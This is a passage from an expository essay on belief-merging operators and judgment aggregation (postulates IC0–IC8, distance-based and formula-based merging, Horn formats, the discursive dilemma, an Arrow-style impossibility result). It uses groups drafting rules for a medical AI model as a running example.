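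Quota operators fail IC6 too. With a quota of 1, merging groups 1 and 3 gives 100 and 011, and merging group 2 alone gives 100. IC6 therefore requires the merge of all three groups to return only 100, but it also returns 011. Quota operators can also violate IC1 by returning nothing, as the quota of 3 does here. In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere and colleagues consider returning everything that μ allows when no interpretation reaches the quota. They reject this because the operators would then lose IC5 and the disjunction property.

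A better repair sets each profile's quota at the highest level that some allowed interpretation reaches. Everaere and colleagues prove that the resulting operator satisfies all nine postulates and is identical to the sum operator with the drastic distance. It returns the behaviors that the largest number of groups accept outright. Under the drastic distance, leximax and leximin also give the same result as the sum, so the choice among these three matters only with a finer distance such as Hamming.

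Leximin refines the operator that uses the highest attainable quota, since its result always lies within that operator's result. In a published example with four bases, three allowed interpretations satisfy two bases each, and none satisfies more. Leximin with the Hamming distance keeps only the interpretation at distance 1 from each of the two bases it does not satisfy. The other two interpretations are at distances 1 and 2 from the bases they do not satisfy.

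Because leximin gives priority to the best-served base, it can produce odd results when the constraint forbids what most groups want. Suppose a law requires a detailed answer and a warning, so that only 110 and 111 remain. A hundred groups want 100, which the law forbids, and one group wants 111. Leximin returns 111 because it satisfies one group completely, and adding more groups that want 100 would not change this. The sum operator returns 110, which is closer to what the other hundred groups want.

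### How much the size of the majority matters

Sum and leximax give different results for the three groups because they already differ on groups 1 and 3 alone. Those two groups disagree on every letter, so each letter of a behavior matches exactly one of them, and their distances always add up to 3. The sum operator ranks all six allowed behaviors equally and returns them all, including 100 and 011. Adding group 2 breaks the tie in favor of 100. Leximax excludes 100 and 011, because each leaves one group at distance 3, and returns the other four behaviors. Group 2 can then choose only among those four, and it prefers 000 and 110.

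The same reasoning applies with more groups. With the sum operator, a majority of one is enough to get 100. With leximax, a thousand groups that want 100 would still get 000 and 110 as long as group 3 kept its position, because 100 is at distance 3 from that group. Groups may find either result hard to accept, because the sum operator's result can contradict a large minority on every letter, while leximax protects one dissenting group as much as a hundred.

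Konieczny and Pino Pérez mention a family between the two, which raises each distance to a fixed power before adding. Squaring is enough to change the result in the example. Behavior 100 then scores 0 + 0 + 9 = 9, while 000 and 110 each score 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and win. Each additional group in the majority adds 1 to the scores of 000 and 110 and nothing to that of 100. With five groups against one, all three behaviors tie, and with six against one, 100 wins. A higher power would require a larger majority. The groups could therefore negotiate how large a majority must be to override a minority completely, instead of choosing between two extremes.

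### A rule that no group wrote

The leximax result, with models 000 and 110, is equivalent to the formula ¬r ∧ (a ↔ w). Under this formula, the assistant never refers the user to a professional, and it adds a warning exactly when it answers in detail. Groups 1 and 2 wanted no warnings, and group 3 wanted a referral. The link between detailed answers and warnings comes from counting the letters on which interpretations differ, not from any judgment about when warnings are useful, though it may look like a sensible compromise.

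The merged rules ban referrals because of μ, a constraint that a regulator introduced to make referrals more informative. Behavior 101, a detailed answer with a referral and no warning, is at distances 1, 1 and 2 from the three groups, as are 000 and 110, so leximax would also return it if μ did not exclude it. The remaining behaviors with a referral, 011 and 111, are further from groups 1 and 2.

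The result also allows 000, in which the assistant does nothing for the user. If the groups consider this unacceptable, they can add a ∨ r to μ, which requires the assistant to answer in detail or make a referral. Of the two behaviors in the result, only 110 meets this requirement, so by IC7 and IC8 the new result is 110. In the full leximax ranking, 010 and 111 come after 000 and 110, followed by 100 and then 011.

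### The co-owners' decision

A published example with four co-owners illustrates this contrast. They are considering a pool, a tennis court and a car park, and building any two would raise the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three, whatever the rent. Owner 3 wants no construction and no rent increase. Owner 4 wants at least the tennis court and the car park, but also no increase.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez find that the sum operator with the Hamming distance selects building all three and raising the rent. Owners 1 and 2 are at distance 0 from this outcome. Owner 3 is at distance 4, the largest possible, and owner 4 is at distance 1, because only the rent differs from what they accept, so the total is 5. Owners 1 and 2 are only half of the group, but they prevail because owner 4 is close to them.

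Leximax instead selects the two outcomes in which only the tennis court or only the car park is built and the rent stays the same. Both are at distance 2 from owners 1 and 2 and distance 1 from owners 3 and 4. The total is 6, which is worse than before, but no owner's distance exceeds 2. As in the medical case, neither outcome satisfies any owner's base. The compromise seems more natural here, because one facility is clearly between none and three, while a warning without an answer is not between an answer and a referral in the same sense.

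### When one letter becomes two

The Hamming distance depends on how the drafters divide behavior into letters. Suppose they use two letters for referrals, r for "refers the user to a professional" and s for "advises the user to see a doctor". The new constraint is (r ↔ s) ∧ ((r ∨ s) → w), so r and s always go together and either requires a warning. Groups 1 and 2 now write {a, ¬w, ¬r, ¬s}, and group 3 writes {¬a, w, r, s}. The assistant still has the same six possible behaviors, and every group wants what it wanted before.

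| Interpretation (a, w, r, s) | Distances to groups 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Leximax list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 4, 0, 0 |
| 0000 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 1100 | 1, 1, 3 | 5 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 0100 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1111 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 0111 | 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 4, 4, 0 |

The sum operator still returns the majority's behavior. But leximax now returns only 0100, a warning with no detailed answer or referral, which it did not return in the original vocabulary. A missing referral now counts twice against 0000 and 1100, which leaves group 3 at distance 3 from both. The user described a lasting symptom but receives just a warning, solely because the drafters had two phrases for one action.

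IC3, the postulate that only meaning counts, does not prevent this because it applies only to bases that are equivalent without the constraint. The bases {a, ¬w, ¬r} and {a, ¬w, ¬r, ¬s} are not, since the first also allows 1001, where the assistant gives a detailed answer and advises seeing a doctor but makes no referral. They become equivalent only when the constraint excludes this behavior. Marquis and Schwind's *Lost in Translation* treats the problem as one of language independence, which it distinguishes from independence of syntax. An operator is language independent if replacing the letters of one vocabulary with formulas of another leaves the result the same, up to translation.

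The effect is larger when only some of the groups use both letters. If groups 1 and 2 keep their original rules and group 3 writes {¬a, w, r, s}, leximax returns 1111, so the assistant answers in detail, warns and refers. Groups 1 and 2 are at distance 2, because their bases leave s open, and group 3 is at distance 1. Group 3 gets both its warning and its referral by writing the referral rule under two names, r and s, whereas under IC3 it would have gained nothing by writing r twice.

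The sum operator's result is harder to change, but it can still change. If group 3 wrote its referral rule under four equivalent names while groups 1 and 2 used one, the total distance for the majority's behavior would rise to 6. The operator would then select a detailed answer with a warning and a referral, which would have a total of 5.

Schwind and colleagues describe a similar case with only two sources. Alice believes that Charles does not live in Lille. Bob believes that Charles lives in Rijsel and that Rijsel is the same city as Lille, under its Flemish name. The constraint also includes this second fact. The sum operator with the Hamming distance returns Bob's view, because it differs from Alice's base by one propositional letter, while hers differs from his by two. Bob gains this advantage by mentioning a fact that has no bearing on where Charles lives.

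Groups could reduce the problem by giving each letter a weight. The operators satisfy the same postulates with any distance that meets the basic requirements, so r and s could count one half each, and leximax would again return 000 and 110. But someone would have to notice that r and s mean the same thing. Real rules contain many terms that overlap without being exact synonyms, such as "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer", and groups might disagree about how much they overlap.

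### Adjusting the bases to the constraint first

In the Lille example, Alice's base is close to Bob's view only because it allows an impossible situation, in which Charles lives in Rijsel but not in Lille. Schwind and colleagues therefore study operators that first "rationalize" every base, adjusting it to the constraint μ. The simplest method adds μ to each base. Alice's base then implies that Charles lives in neither Lille nor Rijsel, so the two views differ on two letters, and the merged result does not settle whether he lives in Lille.

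Adjustment can also recover consequences that a source implies but doesn't state. Alice says that Lyon is north of Aix-en-Provence and that Aix is north of Marseille. Bob agrees about Lyon and Aix but puts Aix south of Marseille. Alice's two statements imply that Lyon is north of Marseille, and nothing Bob says contradicts this. Without adjustment, the sum operator yields only that Lyon is north of Aix. With adjustment, the merged result also includes that Lyon is north of Marseille.

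For the medical question, adding μ to every base removes the advantage that group 3 gained by being the only one to use both r and s. Groups 1 and 2 reject r, so their adjusted bases also rule out s. This brings back the case in which all three groups use both letters and leximax returns only a warning. The adjustment treats the groups equally, but the result still depends on the vocabulary.

When a group's rules contradict the constraint μ, adding μ to its base makes the base inconsistent, and the group has no effect on the merged result. Another method keeps the group in the merge by using a belief revision operator to replace its base with the closest behaviors that satisfy μ. To compare the two methods, suppose we replace group 2 with a group that wants a detailed answer and a referral but no warning (101). The profile is then 100, 101 and 011, with the original constraint r → w.

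| Treatment of the group that wants 101 | Sum | Leximax |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 100, 111 | 111 |
| Add μ, so that the group drops out | all six allowed behaviors | 000, 010, 110, 111 |
| Replace 101 with the closest lawful behaviors, 100 and 111 | 100, 111 | 111 |

In this case the gentler method gives the same results as no adjustment, while the stricter one discards everything the group wanted, including the detailed answer, even though that answer is lawful. This seems too harsh for a legal constraint. But a constraint such as r ↔ s records what the words mean, so no group could want to break it. Drafters could split μ into these two kinds of constraint, adding those about meaning to every base beforehand and applying the legal ones only when selecting the result.

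Schwind and colleagues show that an operator adjusted in either way keeps each of IC0 to IC6 that it originally satisfied, but can lose IC7 and IC8 because a stricter constraint now changes the bases as well as the set of candidates. A developer could then no longer be sure of getting the right rules for a country with stricter laws by removing the unlawful behaviors from an earlier result.

Among the operators that satisfy all nine postulates, only the sum operator with the drastic distance gives the same result whether or not μ is added to every base. This operator returns the allowed behaviors that the largest number of groups accept. Its result depends only on which allowed behaviors each group accepts, so behaviors that μ rules out cannot influence it. Schwind and colleagues compare this to the independence of irrelevant alternatives in social choice theory, which requires a group's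 preference between two options to depend only on how its members compare those two. They also report a 2014 result by Marquis and Schwind that this is the only operator satisfying the nine postulates that is independent of the vocabulary.

This operator is a clear candidate for groups that worry about drafters manipulating the list of letters, but it cannot produce a compromise when some group's preferred behavior is lawful. If none is, it does not distinguish among the lawful behaviors. Under the law that requires a detailed answer and a warning, no group in the original example accepts either 110 or 111, so the operator returns both. The Hamming distance would select 110, with either sum or leximax, because 110 is closer to what the majority accepts and differs by at most two letters from what any group accepts. Measuring near misses requires comparing letters, which also makes the result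 depend on the choice of letters.

### Recording which letters are in dispute

One problem with the Hamming distance is that it reduces a conflict to a number. In *Conflict-Based Merging Operators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2008) instead use diff(ω, ω′), the set of letters on which two interpretations differ. A base can have several models, so an interpretation may conflict with it in several ways, and they keep every such set that does not contain a smaller one. For example, if a base accepts 100 and 011, its conflicts with 000 are {a} and {w, r}. The Hamming distance would record only the size of the smaller set, 1.

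A conflict vector contains, for each base, one set of letters on which an interpretation differs from that base. Everaere and colleagues give an example in which four bases each differ from an interpretation ω₁ on the letter a alone, and from another interpretation, ω₂, on a, b, c and d respectively. All the Hamming distances are 1, so no aggregation function can separate ω₁ from ω₂. They consider ω₁ to involve less conflict, because changing a in ω₁ would satisfy all four bases and no single change to ω₂ would do this. For groups writing rules, ω₁ would leave one issue to negotiate instead of four.

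Everaere and colleagues refine leximax by breaking its ties in favor of the interpretation with fewer disputed letters in total. The refined operator satisfies IC0 to IC4, IC7 and IC8, but not IC5 or IC6. In one of their counterexamples, the results for two subgroups both include 000 and 111, but merging the subgroups together gives only 000. Within each subgroup, both interpretations involve one disputed letter. For 000 it is the same letter in both subgroups, while for 111 the letters differ, so the joint merge counts one disputed letter against 000 and two against 111. This seems reasonable as a judgment about conflict, but it removes an option that both subgroups had accepted. Everaere and colleagues did not settle whether an operator could make such fine distinctions and still satisfy both IC5 and IC6.

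The refinement does not help to choose between 000 and 110 in the medical case. For 000, groups 1 and 2 object to the missing answer, and group 3 to the missing warning and referral. For 110, groups 1 and 2 object to the warning, and group 3 to the detailed answer and the missing referral. Both have three disputed letters, as does every other behavior, because groups 1 and 3 disagree about everything. The conflict vectors do show which letters each group objects to, whereas the distances are 1, 1 and 2 for both behaviors. If groups 1 and 2 said that they could accept a warning but not a missing answer, a comparison of conflict vectors could use this to select 110. The groups would have to supply that information separately, because their bases do not contain it.

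## What changes if the merge works on the written rules themselves?

Distance-based operators use a group's rules only to work out which behaviors the group accepts, and after that the text no longer matters. This is how leximax linked detailed answers to warnings even though no group had written that link. A group that has negotiated a clause with its members, or promised it in public, may prefer that the merge either keep the clause unchanged or drop it. Formula-based operators build the result from the clauses themselves.

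### Pooling the clauses

The approach goes back to *Combining Multiple Knowledge Bases* (Baral, Kraus and Minker, 1991). The basic operator works in three steps:

1. Put the clauses of all the groups into one pool.
2. Find every maximal consistent subset of the pool, where "consistent" means consistent together with μ.
3. Return the disjunction of these subsets, each combined with μ.

The result accepts a behavior if it satisfies μ and every clause in at least one of the subsets. Suppose one group writes {a, w}, another writes {¬w}, and there is no constraint. The maximal consistent subsets are {a, w} and {a, ¬w}. Both contain a, so the assistant must answer in detail, but it may include the warning or leave it out. The result always keeps a clause that conflicts with nothing in the pool.

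In the medical question, the merge returns only the regulator's constraint, μ, and none of the three groups' rules survive. (The calculations for this case are again new.) The pool is {a, ¬a, w, ¬w, r, ¬r}, and each maximal consistent subset contains one clause on each letter. The constraint r → w rules out combining r with ¬w, which leaves six subsets, one for each behavior that μ allows. Their disjunction is equivalent to μ.

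More supporters would not help groups 1 and 2, because the pool contains each clause only once. If nine groups write a and one writes ¬a, the subsets are {a} and {¬a}, and the result doesn't settle whether a holds. A variant of the operator keeps only the subsets with the most clauses, but it counts clauses, not groups. *DA2 merging operators* (Konieczny, Lang and Marquis, 2004) gives an example with four bases (letters renamed): {p, q, s, p → ¬q}, {p, q}, {¬p, ¬q} and {p, p → q}. The basic operator returns only s, while the variant returns s ∧ ¬p, even though three of the four bases contain p. If p is false, both conditionals are true, so the subsets with ¬p contain more clauses.

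The result also depends on when the operator applies the constraint μ. Another variant finds the maximal consistent subsets without μ and then discards those that contradict it. If every group wrote {a, ¬w, r}, the only maximal consistent subset would be the whole base, which violates r → w, so nothing would remain and the operator would fail IC1. A repaired version returns μ in such cases, but this loses the detailed answer, even though no group objected to it. The basic operator keeps a and gives up either ¬w or r, which leaves 100 and 111.

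### Whole bases or single clauses

According to Everaere and colleagues, the main argument for formula-based operators is the disjunction property, which limits the result to behaviors that at least one group accepts. This argument depends on treating each base as a single conjunction, as their paper does. If the groups in the medical question submit a ∧ ¬w ∧ ¬r and ¬a ∧ w ∧ r as whole formulas, each maximal consistent subset contains one formula, and the result is 100 and 011. If they submit the clauses separately, the result also includes 110 and three other behaviors that no group accepts.

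Which of these is better depends on whether the rules make sense on their own. In an example from the same paper, John wants to go to a sushi bar and then watch a movie, while Mary wants risotto and then the theater. If each submits the evening as one formula, only the two original plans remain. If each submits separate clauses, they could have sushi and then go to the theater. Groups writing rules for an assistant would have to make this choice clause by clause, because the operator can keep one clause and drop another if a comma separates them, but not if a conjunction joins them.

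Konieczny and Pino Pérez suggest that anyone who mainly wants the disjunction property use leximin operators instead. These satisfy all nine postulates and are easier to compute, but their results do not depend on how the rules are worded, so they do not help a group that cares about its clauses as written.

### Bringing support back in

A selection function repairs the loss of support by choosing the maximal consistent subsets that best match the original bases. Konieczny proposed three criteria in 2000. The operator can keep the subsets that are consistent with the most bases, those with the smallest total difference from the bases, or those with the largest total overlap. The difference is the number of clauses that appear in only the subset or only the base, and the overlap is the number that appear in both.

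In the medical question, {a, ¬w, ¬r} is consistent with two of the three bases. It differs from the bases by 0, 0 and 6 clauses, a total of 6, and its overlaps with them are 3, 3 and 0, also a total of 6. No other subset does as well on any criterion. For instance, {a, w, ¬r} is consistent with no base and has a total difference of 8 and a total overlap of 5. All three criteria therefore select 100, as does the sum operator with the Hamming distance.

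The survey by Konieczny and Pino Pérez lists which postulates each version satisfies:

| Subsets the operator keeps | Postulates among IC0 to IC8 that fail | Majority postulate |
|---|---|---|
| All maximal consistent subsets | IC3, IC6, IC8 | fails |
| Consistent with the most bases | IC3, IC6, IC8 | holds |
| Smallest total difference | IC3, IC5, IC6 | holds |
| Largest total overlap | IC3, IC4 | holds |

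No formula-based operator in the survey satisfies all nine, and every version in the table fails IC3, the postulate that only meaning counts.

The overlap criterion comes closest to satisfying all nine, but it fails IC4, which is serious for groups that want equal treatment. Suppose one group writes {a, w} and another writes {¬a}. The subsets {a, w} and {¬a, w} both have a total overlap of 2, so the result requires a warning and leaves the detailed answer open. If the first group then adds the redundant clause a ∧ w, its subset grows to {a, w, a ∧ w} with an overlap of 3, and the assistant must answer in detail. The difference criterion still gives a tie, because the extra clause also moves the first group's subset further from the second group's base.

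### Scoring every clause

DA2 operators combine the distance-based approach with attention to clauses. The name stands for a distance and two aggregation steps. Konieczny and colleagues first measure how far an interpretation ω is from each clause φ of a base, which is its distance to the nearest model of φ. A function g then combines these scores within each base:

d(ω, K) = g(d(ω, φ₁), …, d(ω, φₘ))

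The rest works as in an ordinary distance-based operator, with an aggregation function f combining the scores of the bases. With the drastic distance, a clause scores 0 if ω satisfies it and 1 if not. If g is the sum, each group's score is the number of its clauses that the assistant would break. If f is also the sum, the operator minimizes the total number of broken clauses and coincides with the overlap criterion.

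Separate scores also allow a group with contradictory rules to take part. In the example with p, q and s, the first base contradicts itself, because p, q and p → ¬q cannot all be true. An ordinary distance-based operator cannot use this base, since it has no nearest model, and so it loses s, which no other source contradicts. Minimizing the total number of broken clauses makes p, q and s all true, with three clauses broken. Using leximax across the bases instead gives s and exactly one of p and q. Long rule books drafted by several people may well contain such contradictions, and discarding everything else in them would be harsh.

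The second aggregation step does not move reasoning with the merged base into a harder complexity class, whereas operators that use all maximal consistent subsets can make it a level harder. Groups could also weight their clauses, for example by counting a rule on referrals double.

### How much the commas matter

Because g works on the clauses, two equivalent wordings can lead to different results. In the medical question, each group can list its three clauses separately or join them into one formula. The following results use the drastic distance and the sum within each base:

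| How the groups write their rules | Sum across groups | Leximax across groups |
|---|---|---|
| All use three clauses | 100 | 000, 110 |
| All use one formula | 100 | 100 |
| Groups 1 and 2 use three clauses, group 3 uses one formula | 100 | 100 |
| Groups 1 and 2 use one formula, group 3 uses three clauses | 011 | 011 |

When all the groups list their clauses separately, counting broken clauses is the same as counting differing letters, so the results match those for the Hamming distance. When every group uses one formula, all departures from a group's wishes count the same, and the compromises disappear. In the last row, the minority, group 3, gets exactly what it wants, because behavior 011 breaks only one formula for each of groups 1 and 2, a total of 2, while 100 breaks all three of group 3's clauses. No operator that satisfies the nine postulates could select 011 here.

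Konieczny and colleagues identify the condition that prevents such effects. Every DA2 operator satisfies IC0, IC1, IC2, IC7 and IC8. A DA2 operator satisfies all nine postulates exactly when f has the three properties that ordinary distance-based operators need, and g gives any consistent set of clauses the same score as their conjunction. The condition on g means that the way a consistent base is split into clauses doesn't affect its score. Taking the maximum of the drastic distances meets this condition, because a base then scores 1 if the assistant breaks any clause. With the sum in both steps, or the sum followed by leximax, only IC3 and IC4 fail.

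### When wording should count

A group might have good reason to want its wording to affect the merge. Konieczny and colleagues view different clauses in a base as distinct reasons for the same information, and the comma between them as a connective with a different meaning from ∧. A group can then express whether it wants two things separately or only together, which IC3 prevents.

In this example, one group wants a detailed answer and a warning, and a second group writes only ¬w. The table shows what happens when the operator minimizes the total number of broken clauses. Only the letters a and w matter, so two digits are enough.

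| First group's base | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| {a, w} | 10, 11 | a detailed answer, with or without a warning |
| {a ∧ w} | 00, 10, 11 | anything except a warning alone |
| {a ∧ w, a → w} | 00, 11 | both or neither |

All three bases have the same single model, 11. In the first, the group still values a detailed answer without the warning, and it gets one. In the second, the group places no value on getting only one of the two. The third adds a clause that follows logically from a ∧ w, but the clause makes the operator treat a detailed answer without a warning as worse than no answer. A group concerned about alarming medical details might intend this.

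This helps only if the drafters choose their wording for that purpose. One organization's lawyers may split every rule into numbered clauses while another group writes in paragraphs, and the operator cannot distinguish habit from intent. One could score each group by the share of its clauses that the assistant breaks rather than the number. In the last row of the medical table, both operators would then return 100. But every minor rule a group added would reduce the weight of its important ones, so a group might leave rules out. It seems safer to have all groups fill in the same list of clauses and to allow packages or extra clauses only where a group gives a reason.

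### Writing the result back as rules

A merge that works on models produces a set of interpretations, which someone then has to write down. Propositional logic can express any such set, but perhaps not in the form the groups used. Creignou and colleagues point out that people who merge sets of rules expect the result to be in the same readable format. Restricted formats can also make reasoning much faster.

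The best-known restricted format is the Horn rule, which *Merging in the Horn fragment* (Haret 2014) defines as a rule of the form "if these conditions all hold, then this". Each condition is a letter, and the conclusion is a single letter or a contradiction. A rule whose conclusion is a contradiction forbids its conditions from all holding together, and a letter on its own is a rule without conditions. All the bases in the medical question are Horn, and so is r → w. The formula a ∨ w is not Horn, because it requires at least one of a and w without specifying which.

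Horn rules can express a set of interpretations only if the set is closed under intersection. A letter is true in the intersection of two interpretations exactly when it is true in both, so the intersection of 100 and 010 is 000. To see why closure is necessary, suppose two interpretations satisfy the rule "if p and q, then s". If p and q are true in their intersection, they are true in both interpretations, so s is true in both and therefore in the intersection. The same argument covers rules that forbid something.

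Now suppose that three groups want 111, 100 and 010 respectively, again under r → w. Each can state its wish in Horn rules. The sum operator with the drastic distance returns all three behaviors, because each has the support of one group. But 100 and 010 would force 000 into any Horn version of the result, and 000 is not in it. In full propositional logic, the result is equivalent to four rules:

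- If the assistant refers the user, it answers in detail.
- If it refers the user, it adds a warning.
- If it answers in detail and adds a warning, it refers the user.
- It answers in detail or adds a warning, or both.

The first three are Horn rules and the last is not. Without the last rule, the assistant may also do nothing. Replacing letters with their opposites, such as "withholds the details" for a, does not help here, because some intersection is missing whichever letters the drafters replace.

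The problem can arise even with a single base. In an example from *Merging in the Horn Fragment* (Haret, Rümmele and Woltran, 2015), the base requires two things and a constraint forbids having both. The sum and leximax operators with the Hamming distance return "one or the other, but not both", which no set of Horn rules can express.

Creignou and colleagues repair existing operators in three ways. One adds the missing interpretations, in this case 000. Another selects a single interpretation according to an order fixed in advance. The third selects a single interpretation only if the result contains nothing that any group accepts, and otherwise adds the missing ones. All three repairs preserve IC0 to IC3, but none preserves IC6 or IC8 when applied to the sum and leximax operators. Selecting a single interpretation preserves IC5 and IC7 but violates IC4, since the order can favor one of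 two groups.

The format chosen for the rules affects what the assistant may do, because what a repair adds depends on the format. Creignou and colleagues also study Krom formulas, in which each clause joins at most two letters or negated letters with "or". If a set of interpretations can be expressed by Krom formulas, it must contain the letter-by-letter majority of any three of its members. For 111, 100 and 010, the majority is 110, so the Krom closure adds a detailed answer with a warning, while the Horn closure adds doing nothing.

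Haret and colleagues instead look for operators whose results are always Horn. They require a ranking in which the best interpretations under any Horn constraint form a set that Horn rules can express. Any suitable family of such rankings yields an operator that satisfies all nine postulates. The converse fails. One can normally recover an operator's ranking by applying it to constraints that allow exactly two interpretations, but no Horn constraint allows exactly 100 and 010. As a result, some operators satisfy the nine postulates even though the rankings they imply contain cycles. Haret and colleagues add a postulate that rules out such cycles, strengthen some of the others, and construct an operator that satisfies them all.

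Finding one was difficult. In an earlier attempt, Haret tested a ranking from Delgrande and Peppas's work on Horn revision. It puts a base's own models first and orders the rest of the interpretations by number of true letters, fewest first. This keeps the result Horn, because the intersection of two interpretations never has more true letters than either one. But when one base accepts only 000 and another only 111, adding up the ranks gives 000 a score of 1 and 111 a score of 3. The lower score wins, so the operator favors the first base and violates IC4.

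Even an operator that satisfies IC4 cannot fully avoid this tendency towards inaction. Suppose one group wants only a detailed answer (100), another wants only a warning (010), and the constraint forbids referrals and forbids giving both an answer and a warning. The allowed behaviors are then 100, 010 and 000 (doing nothing). IC4 requires the result to contain both groups' wishes or neither. If it contains both, the Horn format adds 000, and if it contains neither, only 000 is left. Either way, the merged rules allow the assistant to do nothing, although both groups rejected that. The groups could rule out inaction by adding "answer in detail or warn" to the constraint, but they would then have to accept rules outside the Horn format.

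## Does merging escape the paradoxes and manipulation of voting?

Merging resembles an election in which the interpretations are the candidates and each group's base approves some of them and rejects the rest. Social choice theory has shown that voting methods can produce contradictory results and reward dishonest voters, and some of these problems carry over to merging. (Calculations without a named source are again new.)

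### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three groups have to decide whether an assistant should refuse a certain kind of request. They use p for "a full answer could cause serious harm", q for "the user could not easily find the answer elsewhere" and r for "the assistant should refuse". They agree that it should refuse exactly when p and q both hold, so μ is r ↔ (p ∧ q), which allows 000, 010, 100 and 111.

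| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority on each letter | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every group respects μ, but the majority's answers violate it because most groups accept each of the two reasons for refusing and most reject the refusal. This is the doctrinal paradox from the courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit renamed it the discursive dilemma in 2001 because any group that decides several connected questions can face it.

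Two common procedures avoid the paradox. Under the premise-based procedure, the groups vote on p and q and derive r, so the assistant refuses. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on r, so it does not refuse. Whoever chooses the procedure therefore determines whether the assistant refuses.

A merging operator compares only the interpretations that μ allows:

| Interpretation | Distances to A, B, C | Sum | Leximax list |
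|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 100 | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 010 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 000 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 3, 1, 1 |

μ rules out the majority's answer, 110, which would otherwise win with a total distance of 3. Sum and leximax both return the three groups' own positions instead. The merged base is consistent and entails that at least one of p and q holds, but it does not settle whether the assistant should refuse.

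*Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pigozzi, 2006) applies merging to this problem. Pigozzi concludes that the paradox arises only when a procedure fails to exclude inconsistent collective judgments, and a merging operator uses μ to exclude them. This is correct, but in the three-group case the operator replaces a contradiction with a tie.

The tie usually disappears with more groups. If three groups hold 111, two hold 100 and two hold 010, voting letter by letter again gives 110. The sum operator returns 111, with a total distance of 8, so the assistant refuses although four of the seven groups oppose refusing. If two groups hold 111, three hold 100 and two hold 010, the vote still gives 110, but the sum operator returns 100 and the assistant does not refuse. The operator agrees with the premise-based procedure in the first case and with the conclusion-based procedure in the second.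 It picks the position that the most groups hold, because any two of the three positions are at distance 2.

### Conditions on collective judgments

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions. Four of its standard conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, have more or less close counterparts in merging:

| Condition | What it requires | Counterpart in merging |
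|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure accepts every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments | Operators accept every profile, including bases that leave letters open |
| Collective rationality | The collective judgments are consistent and complete | IC0 and IC1 require consistency, but no postulate requires completeness |
| Independence | The collective answer to a question depends only on the individual answers to that question | None |
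| Unanimity preservation | The group accepts whatever every member accepts | IC2 when the bases are compatible with each other and with μ, and otherwise the disjunction property |

Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that if the questions are connected richly enough, as they already are in the court case, only a dictatorship (a procedure that always adopts the judgments of one fixed member) meets all four conditions. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, takes such results to mean that there are too many ways to aggregate, not that aggregation is impossible.

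Merging operators avoid the result because they may leave questions open and because they violate independence. For example, if group B changes its mind about q and adopts 111, the groups still answer yes, yes and no on p, but the sum operator now returns 111, so the merged base accepts p, which it previously left open. Independence seems a poor requirement for questions that μ connects, since a group's view on q is relevant to what the groups together can consistently say about p. But without independence, a group may be able to influence the answer to one question by misreporting its view on another.

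### An impossibility theorem for merging

Arrow's theorem, from social choice theory, states that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one meets a few plausible conditions at once. In *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016) prove a version for merging.

They first give the operator more information. Each agent has an epistemic state instead of a base, and this state can be a full ranking of the interpretations, with ties allowed. A profile also records which agent holds which state, so that a dictator can be identified. They leave out the fairness postulate IC4, partly because it would exclude some sensible results. In their example, Anne ranks four routes from first to fourth, while Bob prefers the fourth and is indifferent among the others. The first route seems a good choice for both, although only Anne ranks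 it first.

Their basic postulates include counterparts of IC7 and IC8 and guarantee that each profile has a collective ranking. The theorem adds three assumptions:

- Standard Domain: an agent may rank any three interpretations in any order, with or without ties.
- Pareto: if every agent ranks ω above ω′, so does the group.
- Independence: how the group ranks ω and ω′ depends only on how each agent ranks these two.

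One agent is therefore a dictator, meaning that whenever that agent ranks ω above ω′, so does the group. The other agents can affect the group's ranking only where the dictator is indifferent.

A set of agents is decisive if the group ranks one interpretation above another whenever all members of the set do. The proof is a search for the smallest decisive set.

1. By Pareto, the set of all agents is decisive.
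2. If a set D prevails on one pair against everyone else, it is decisive on every pair. Suppose D gets ω₁ ranked above ω₂ although all others disagree. Let the members of D rank ω₁ first, ω₂ second and ω₃ third. Let the others put ω₂ first and order ω₁ and ω₃ as they like. Standard Domain allows these rankings. The group then ranks ω₁ above ω₂ because D prevails, and ω₂ above ω₃ by Pareto, so it ranks ω₁ above ω₃. The others' views on ω₁ and ω₃ were arbitrary, so by Independence D is decisive on this pair too. Similar steps reach all other pairs.
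3. Take a decisive set D with as few members as possible, and suppose that it has at least two. Pick one member, i, and consider these rankings:

| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | ω₁ | ω₂ | ω₃ |
| Other members of D | ω₂ | ω₃ | ω₁ |
| Everyone outside D | ω₃ | ω₁ | ω₂ |

4. All of D ranks ω₂ above ω₃, so the group does too. If the group also ranked ω₂ above ω₁, the other members of D would have prevailed on that pair without i. By step 2 they would be decisive, but D was the smallest decisive set. So the group ranks ω₁ at least as high as ω₂, and therefore above ω₃.
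5. Only i ranks ω₁ above ω₃, so i has prevailed alone and is decisive by step 2. This again contradicts the choice of D. The smallest decisive set therefore has one member, who is the dictator.

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez define versions of the sum and maximum operators for full rankings. Both versions satisfy Standard Domain and Pareto, and neither has a dictator, so both must violate Independence.

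Operators on ordinary bases fall outside the theorem for a different reason, which is that a base contains too little information for Standard Domain. With two letters there are only 15 consistent bases up to equivalence, and an operator assigns one ranking to each. There are 24 ways to choose three of the four interpretations and order them strictly, and 12 ways to put one first with two others tied behind it. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez show that if 15 rankings cover all 24 strict patterns, they can cover at most 4 of the 12 patterns with ties. They expect the same to hold for more letters but consider the counting too complicated.

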